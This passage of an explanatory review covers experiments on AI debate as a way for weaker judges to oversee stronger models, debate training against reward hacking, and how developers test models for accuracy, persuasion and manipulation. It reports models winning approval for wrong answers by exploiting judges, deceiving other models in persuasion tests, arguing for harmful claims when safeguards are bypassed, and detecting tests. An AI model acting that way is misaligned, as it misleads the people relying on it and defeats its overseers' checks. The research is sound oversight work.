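Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level science, with AI systems as both debaters and judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On other questions it made little or no difference. Judges who could read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passages.

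Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline, because it makes the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real AI systems don't do. When they let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that came without an article. Judges followed its wrong choices about as readily as its right ones. With a debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones.

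Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, and a debate lowers this to 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right half the time, debate raises judge accuracy from 50% to 65%. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, debate lowers it slightly, from 77% to 75%. So an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can make debate look better than it would be with a mostly reliable system.

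*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems and let both sides take whatever position they believed. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

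In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was involved. One judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with a lone adviser, but in only 31% with a debate. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single good objection worked as well as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

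### Judges with opinions about Covid

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about Covid, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong opinions than the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Scientific papers supplied the ground truth. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the debate or consultation.

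| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). But debate improved both groups' accuracy by 7 points. The advantage differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics, if anything, more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage could also be due to chance.

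Consultancy barely changed accuracy overall because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out, much as they did in the quiz experiment with Claude. Combining the paper's figures for different kinds of session shows that a consultant with the correct answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while one with the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

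Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The researchers measured this with a Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after talking to a single adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

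Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the results can't show whether debate would help people who have strong opinions about the climate.

### Judges with little knowledge of the subject

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each judge picked one of two statements as true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had supported research into them and then given up. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic airliner. The researchers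 told the judges not to look anything up, and no software marked quotations as genuine.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same pair of statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the consultant group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

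The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger than the evidence that its final accuracy beat chance. The group finished with 53 of 92 answers correct (57.6%), and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Because the group started unusually low, guessing again could have raised its score. But if the judges had only been guessing again, right and wrong answers should have changed at similar rates. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one.

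Two other groups in the study also read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI systems. Including the answers they gave before the discussion brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is clearly better than chance, so the benefit seems real but modest.

People's general beliefs about the technology made a large difference to their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who correctly believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft existed, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who believed the opposite. The second group improved more, but most of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

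### What one judge's verdict is worth

Suppose an observer learns only which statement one of these judges chose. If judges are right 57.6% of the time whichever statement is true, the likelihood ratio is 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.36. The verdict would raise the chosen statement's probability from 50% to 57.6%, or from 10% to about 13%. Raising it from 50% to 95% would require ten independent judges to all choose the same statement.

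The next table applies the same calculation to human judges in all four experiments.

| Verdict after a debate | Judge accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Moves 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, one judge | 88% | 7.3 | 45% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one judge | 84% | 5.3 | 37% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one judge | 70.1% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Carro and colleagues, weighted vote of three | 65.3% | 1.9 | 17% |
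| Carro and colleagues, one judge | 57.6% | 1.4 | 13% |

The top two rows come from the story experiments with verified quotations. Even in those experiments, a claim that started with a 10% chance of being true is still more likely false than true after one verdict in its favor. The figures also reflect what the judges already knew. They knew a lot in the Covid experiment, where they were right 63.2% of the time before the debate.

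Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and held a vote in each group, giving more weight to the more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, so the weighting added only two correct groups. Majority voting alone would produce most of the gain over a single judge, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time reach a correct majority about 63% of the time. Larger groups might do better still, but judges of the same debate all lack the information it left out. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

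A judge's confidence is useful too. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, a ratio of 3 right judgements to 1 wrong. Only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges and got mixed results. This table shows how accurate several models were when the researchers hadn't assigned them any beliefs.

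| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little and could still lead them to abandon correct answers. The human judges knew fewer of the answers beforehand, so a debate could help them more.

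In other tests, the researchers told the models to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 usually stuck to the false one, and debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than resisting the argument. Assigned beliefs don't always make AI judges worse. In the Covid experiment, AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona and 70.1% for people.

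Discussion among AI judges could favour the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1% when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong. A panel of identical judges may be little better than one judge, because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

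A confident tone can also mislead AI judges. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave one copy of a model a correct answer to explain neutrally and another copy a false answer to defend forcefully, with no room for doubt. Each side spoke once, and a third copy chose between them. The study tested five small models, and all of them sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

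To capture this, the researchers weight each mistake by the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge gets three questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and seven right with a confidence of 0.5. The ordinary error rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 2.7 ÷ 6.2, or 44%. The experiment shows that small models can be fooled when only the side with the false answer tries to persuade. It provides little evidence about debates between equals, because the side with the true answer was told not to persuade and had no chance to reply.

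### Training models through debate

In the experiments described so far, the debaters had fixed abilities. The original proposal was to train them using the judge's verdicts, and Google DeepMind's researchers did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution in one version, while in the other it also saw a critic's attack on the solution, and the critic earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

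Without a critic, the model increasingly won approval for wrong answers by exploiting the judge's mistakes, but adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy at solving the problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. In practice, the stability matters more than the small 2-point gain, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the peak.

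In another test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training with the judge's rewards overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problems was an easier way to win. This happened with and without a critic, which suggests that correct answers had an advantage with this judge on these problems even without a debate.

In a further, less encouraging test, the researchers rewarded a critic only when it led the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though one trained only to say whether solutions were correct learned to do so accurately. Identifying correct solutions was evidently easier to learn than convincing the judge. The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's attacks to keep the two roles balanced, and they warn that questions without a checkable answer may give different results.

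### What a public debate lacks

Every question in these experiments had one answer that the researchers counted as correct. Many motions in public debates have no such answer because they depend on values or predictions. Even a factual answer can be doubtful. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements without having experts check them. They counted it as true that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an organ.

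Evidence that the judge can trust seems to matter a great deal. Human judges did best when software confirmed that quotations were genuine and worst when the debaters could contradict each other about Concorde. The experiments also differed in their subjects and debaters, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helped only judges who checked what they heard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* presents a related mathematical model, in which a verdict's reliability depends on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person does the check wrongly.

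Competition between AI advisers may matter less for a judge's accuracy than giving the judge something to check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge could verify, which raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average. At a public debate, a speaker can quote a report, but nobody checks the quotation or shows the audience the text around it.

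The debaters in most of the experiments were also closely matched. Two copies of one model have the same skill, and in the story experiments both sides had read the whole story. Speakers at a public debate are rarely so well matched.

Finally, the researchers asked judges which answer was correct, and sometimes rewarded them for getting it right. Audiences at public debates vote on whether they agree with a motion, and face no consequences for being wrong. None of these experiments changed only the question judges were asked, so the size of its effect is unknown.

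Scoring by swing, which puts the side the audience already believes at a disadvantage, can also reverse a correct result. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the true statement 79% of the time, so a majority vote would usually have favoured the truth. But its support for the true statements had fallen by 6 points, so the false side would have won a live debate scored by swing.

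## How AI developers test for accuracy and for persuasion

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests of the model and their results. Tests of accuracy, which measure how often a model gets facts right, are mostly separate from tests of persuasion, which measure how well it convinces people or other models. Neither kind usually measures whether the people the model convinced ended up with the right answer.

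### Quiz questions and long answers

SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024, has more than 4,000 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, such as a name or a date. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

How a test scores unanswered questions can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 50 right. The first model ranks higher if only correct answers count. But AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in 2025, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Under those rules, the first model scores 20 and the second scores 40.

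The scores don't measure how often models make errors in everyday use, because SimpleQA's designers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about some of the company's safety tests, which it built from conversations that its existing models handled badly.

A quiz score is also a poor guide to how accurate a model will be in a long argument. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a speech with 25 claims has only a 28% chance of containing no errors. Instructions can also reduce accuracy, as the information prompt did for some models in the UK persuasion experiments.

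The biggest difference is that the examiner chooses the subject in a quiz, while the speaker decides which facts to mention in an argument. An AI system could answer every question about the town's motorway closure correctly and still leave the closure out of a speech about speed cameras.

Some benchmarks do mark long answers. For LongFact, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released in 2024, a model writes at length about a subject. Software then splits the answer into individual facts and searches Google for evidence on each. The score combines two quantities:

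score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the facts that the search supports. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by a target number, capped at 1. With a target of 20, an answer that gives five facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 40%. An answer with 25 facts, 20 of them supported, scores 89% despite its five unsupported facts.

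That makes sense for someone who wants a detailed encyclopedia entry. If applied to arguments, it would reward claim density, which is correlated with persuasiveness in many of the experiments. Any 20 supported facts also reach the target, even if they leave out the one that would change a reader's mind.

### Persuasion tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI (2024) published persuasion results in the system card for o1, its first series of models trained to reason at length before answering. The best-known test uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model writes a reply to a post, and its score is the probability that human raters find that reply more persuasive than a randomly selected human one.

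OpenAI reported that o1 and several of its other models scored about 80% to 90%, and said that showing clearly superhuman performance would require a score above 95%. Many forum replies are hasty, so these scores are less impressive than they may sound. A reply better than 85% of human replies would beat all of ten randomly chosen ones only about 20% of the time, so a forum user with ten human replies would usually have at least one better than the model's.

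The raters also judge whether a reply is persuasive, which isn't the same as being persuaded by it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, higher-rated arguments were no better at changing beliefs. The ChangeMyView score also doesn't depend on accuracy, so a made-up statistic that the raters found convincing would raise it.

In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from January 2025, OpenAI listed ChangeMyView alongside three other tests.

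| Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Raters find the model's reply more persuasive than a human one |
| Political Persuasion Parallel Generation | Raters find the model's short political message more persuasive than one from a person or another model |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o donates money to the model in a simulated game |
| MakeMeSay | The model tricks GPT-4o into saying a particular keyword |

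In the last two tests, the target is another AI system. These tests are easy to repeat and expose nobody to manipulation, but a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person, or vice versa. None of the four tests assigns the model true and false sides to argue, so they can't measure whether the true side has an advantage.

OpenAI rated o3-mini's persuasion risk as Medium because its writing was about as persuasive as human writing but not better than that of top human writers. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place, so a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release.

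### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI removed persuasion in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

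A risk now has to meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, something people couldn't have caused with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to put right. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't fit, mainly citing its definition of severe harm, and didn't go through the criteria one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

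This reasoning has some merit. Most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI system fades within months, and a conversation that could kill thousands of people is hard to name. But some decisions can't be reversed when opinions drift back. A campaign that shifts votes by 2 points on election day can change the result of a close election, even if every voter returns to their old view by the next poll.

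The decision drew criticism. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion hadn't even become a Research Category, the framework's list of risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. Nuclear risks are on that list even though OpenAI says it can't fully study them without access to classified information, so being hard to measure doesn't by itself explain why persuasion is missing.

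OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

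Monitoring can catch a network of accounts that all push the same story. It is less suited to a case like the town debate, where one user asks for a speech and nothing about the request looks like misuse. Monitoring also doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, so a company that relies on it alone would learn about a large jump in persuasiveness only after release.

In August 2026, OpenAI was planning to revise its Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In October, it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now be open about what they don't know and help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet these guidelines.

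### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety rules five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, and the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public.

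Google DeepMind doesn't say how many percentage points count as "substantially", and it calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. OpenAI made a similar argument for leaving persuasion out of its framework. The two companies seem to disagree more about whether a slower danger belongs in this kind of framework than about how dangerous persuasion is.

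The company based its tests on nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, described in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Researchers measured each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned them to an AI system explicitly instructed to manipulate, an AI system without those instructions, or a comparison group that didn't use AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act, for example by making simulated investments. The AI systems were least effective on health, where participants chose dietary supplements. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a single persuasion score could be misleading.

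King distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Paltering is hard to classify this way because it also relies on facts and evidence. Researchers would miss it if they only counted fear appeals or false urgency in a transcript, but they would detect it if they compared people's beliefs with the ground truth.

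### Tests of whether a model tries to persuade

The Google DeepMind researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how often it changed minds. The model used these tactics most often when instructed to manipulate, but how often it used them didn't consistently predict its success.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures only whether an AI system tries to persuade. The system is given a statement to promote, which may be harmful, and converses with a second system playing a person who doubts it. That person's starting belief is chosen at random between 0 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. A third model uses the conversation to classify whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. The test can also use separate software to detect refusals.

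If the persuader argues for joining a terrorist group and the simulated listener is unmoved, the test still records an attempt. It is designed to count attempts because a model that makes the argument to one sceptic will make it to thousands of people, some of whom may be easier to convince. This also makes the result depend less on how realistically the listener responds. That dependence is a serious weakness of tests such as MakeMePay. The researchers found that many models often argued for harmful positions, and that bypassing their safeguards could make them do so more often.

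Estimates of harm have to combine willingness and persuasiveness. Suppose one model agrees to promote a false claim in 90% of conversations and convinces 10% of the listeners it tries to persuade. Another agrees in 20% and convinces 40%. The first misleads 9 people in 100 and the second misleads 8, although the second is four times as persuasive. Companies can change willingness through training without making a model less capable. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 was far less willing than GPT-4o.

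However, a model that refuses a request in a test may not refuse it in use. Some models can detect tests, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A staged conversation about a notorious conspiracy theory is probably easier to detect as a test than a routine request for advice.

### Persuasive techniques in everyday conversations

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) audits how often AI models use persuasive techniques when users haven't asked them to argue for anything. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in conversations with an AI playing the user, whose replies followed one of 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional. Each combination of question, style and model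 ran once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

Another model checked the assistants' messages for 40 persuasion techniques. In the conversations with minimal instructions, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 messages, compared with 63.4% of 372 of the most popular human comments on the same posts. The most common technique was a logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the AI messages and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

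The near-100% figure depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. Giving reasons counts as a logical appeal, so almost any explanation of why the sky is blue would qualify. A long answer is also more likely than a short comment to contain at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues say that finding a technique doesn't show that a message persuades anyone. They didn't measure users' beliefs, because the users were simulated, and they didn't check whether the messages were accurate.

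In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the messages contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement may be kind, but it could also reinforce a harmful belief. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of messages prompting the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%, while logical appeals became more common. An experiment that tells every model to persuade is therefore a poor guide to how the same models treat someone who only wants advice.

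### A scorecard for two AI debaters

A better scorecard would include accuracy, omissions, persuasion and what listeners believe at the end. The figures in this example are invented.

Two AI debaters, A and B, each talk to thousands of people about questions with one right and one wrong answer. A coin toss decides which answer the debater defends. In a control group that talks to neither debater, 50% of people choose the right answer. The persuasive effect is the increase over this group in the share of people who choose the debater's answer. For each question, the researchers also list five facts that could change a sensible listener's mind, such as the motorway closure in the town debate, and count how many the debater leaves out when it defends the wrong answer.

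| Invented results | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 95% | 88% |
| Important facts left out, of five | 2 | 4 |
| Persuasive effect on the true side | 12 points | 24 points |
| Persuasive effect on the false side | 6 points | 22 points |
| Average persuasive effect | 9 points | 23 points |
| Listeners who are right after hearing the true side | 62% | 74% |
| Listeners who are right after hearing the false side | 44% | 28% |
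| Listeners who are right overall | 53% | 51% |

A scores higher on claim accuracy, and B scores much higher on persuasion. A also scores higher on listeners' accuracy, but only by 2 points, because B's listeners are right more often than A's when their debater defends the truth and wrong much more often when it doesn't. The researchers would need roughly 5,000 listeners per debater to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

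A's listeners could do worse than B's even if A's claims were more accurate. Suppose A started leaving out four of the five facts, as B does, and its effect when arguing the false side rose from 6 points to 12. Only 38% of the listeners who heard A argue that side would then be right, and A's overall figure would fall to 50%, below B's. Its claim accuracy could stay at 95%, so a developer who tracked only that number wouldn't notice the change.

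The ranking also depends on how often each debater argues for the truth, which the coin toss sets at 50%. With the original figures, B's listeners do better than A's once both debaters argue for the right answer in more than about 57% of conversations. At 90%, 69% of B's listeners are right, compared with 60% of A's. A company whose model is nearly always right might reasonably prefer B. But if somebody else used the models only to spread falsehoods, 72% of B's listeners would end up with the wrong answer, compared with 56% of A's.
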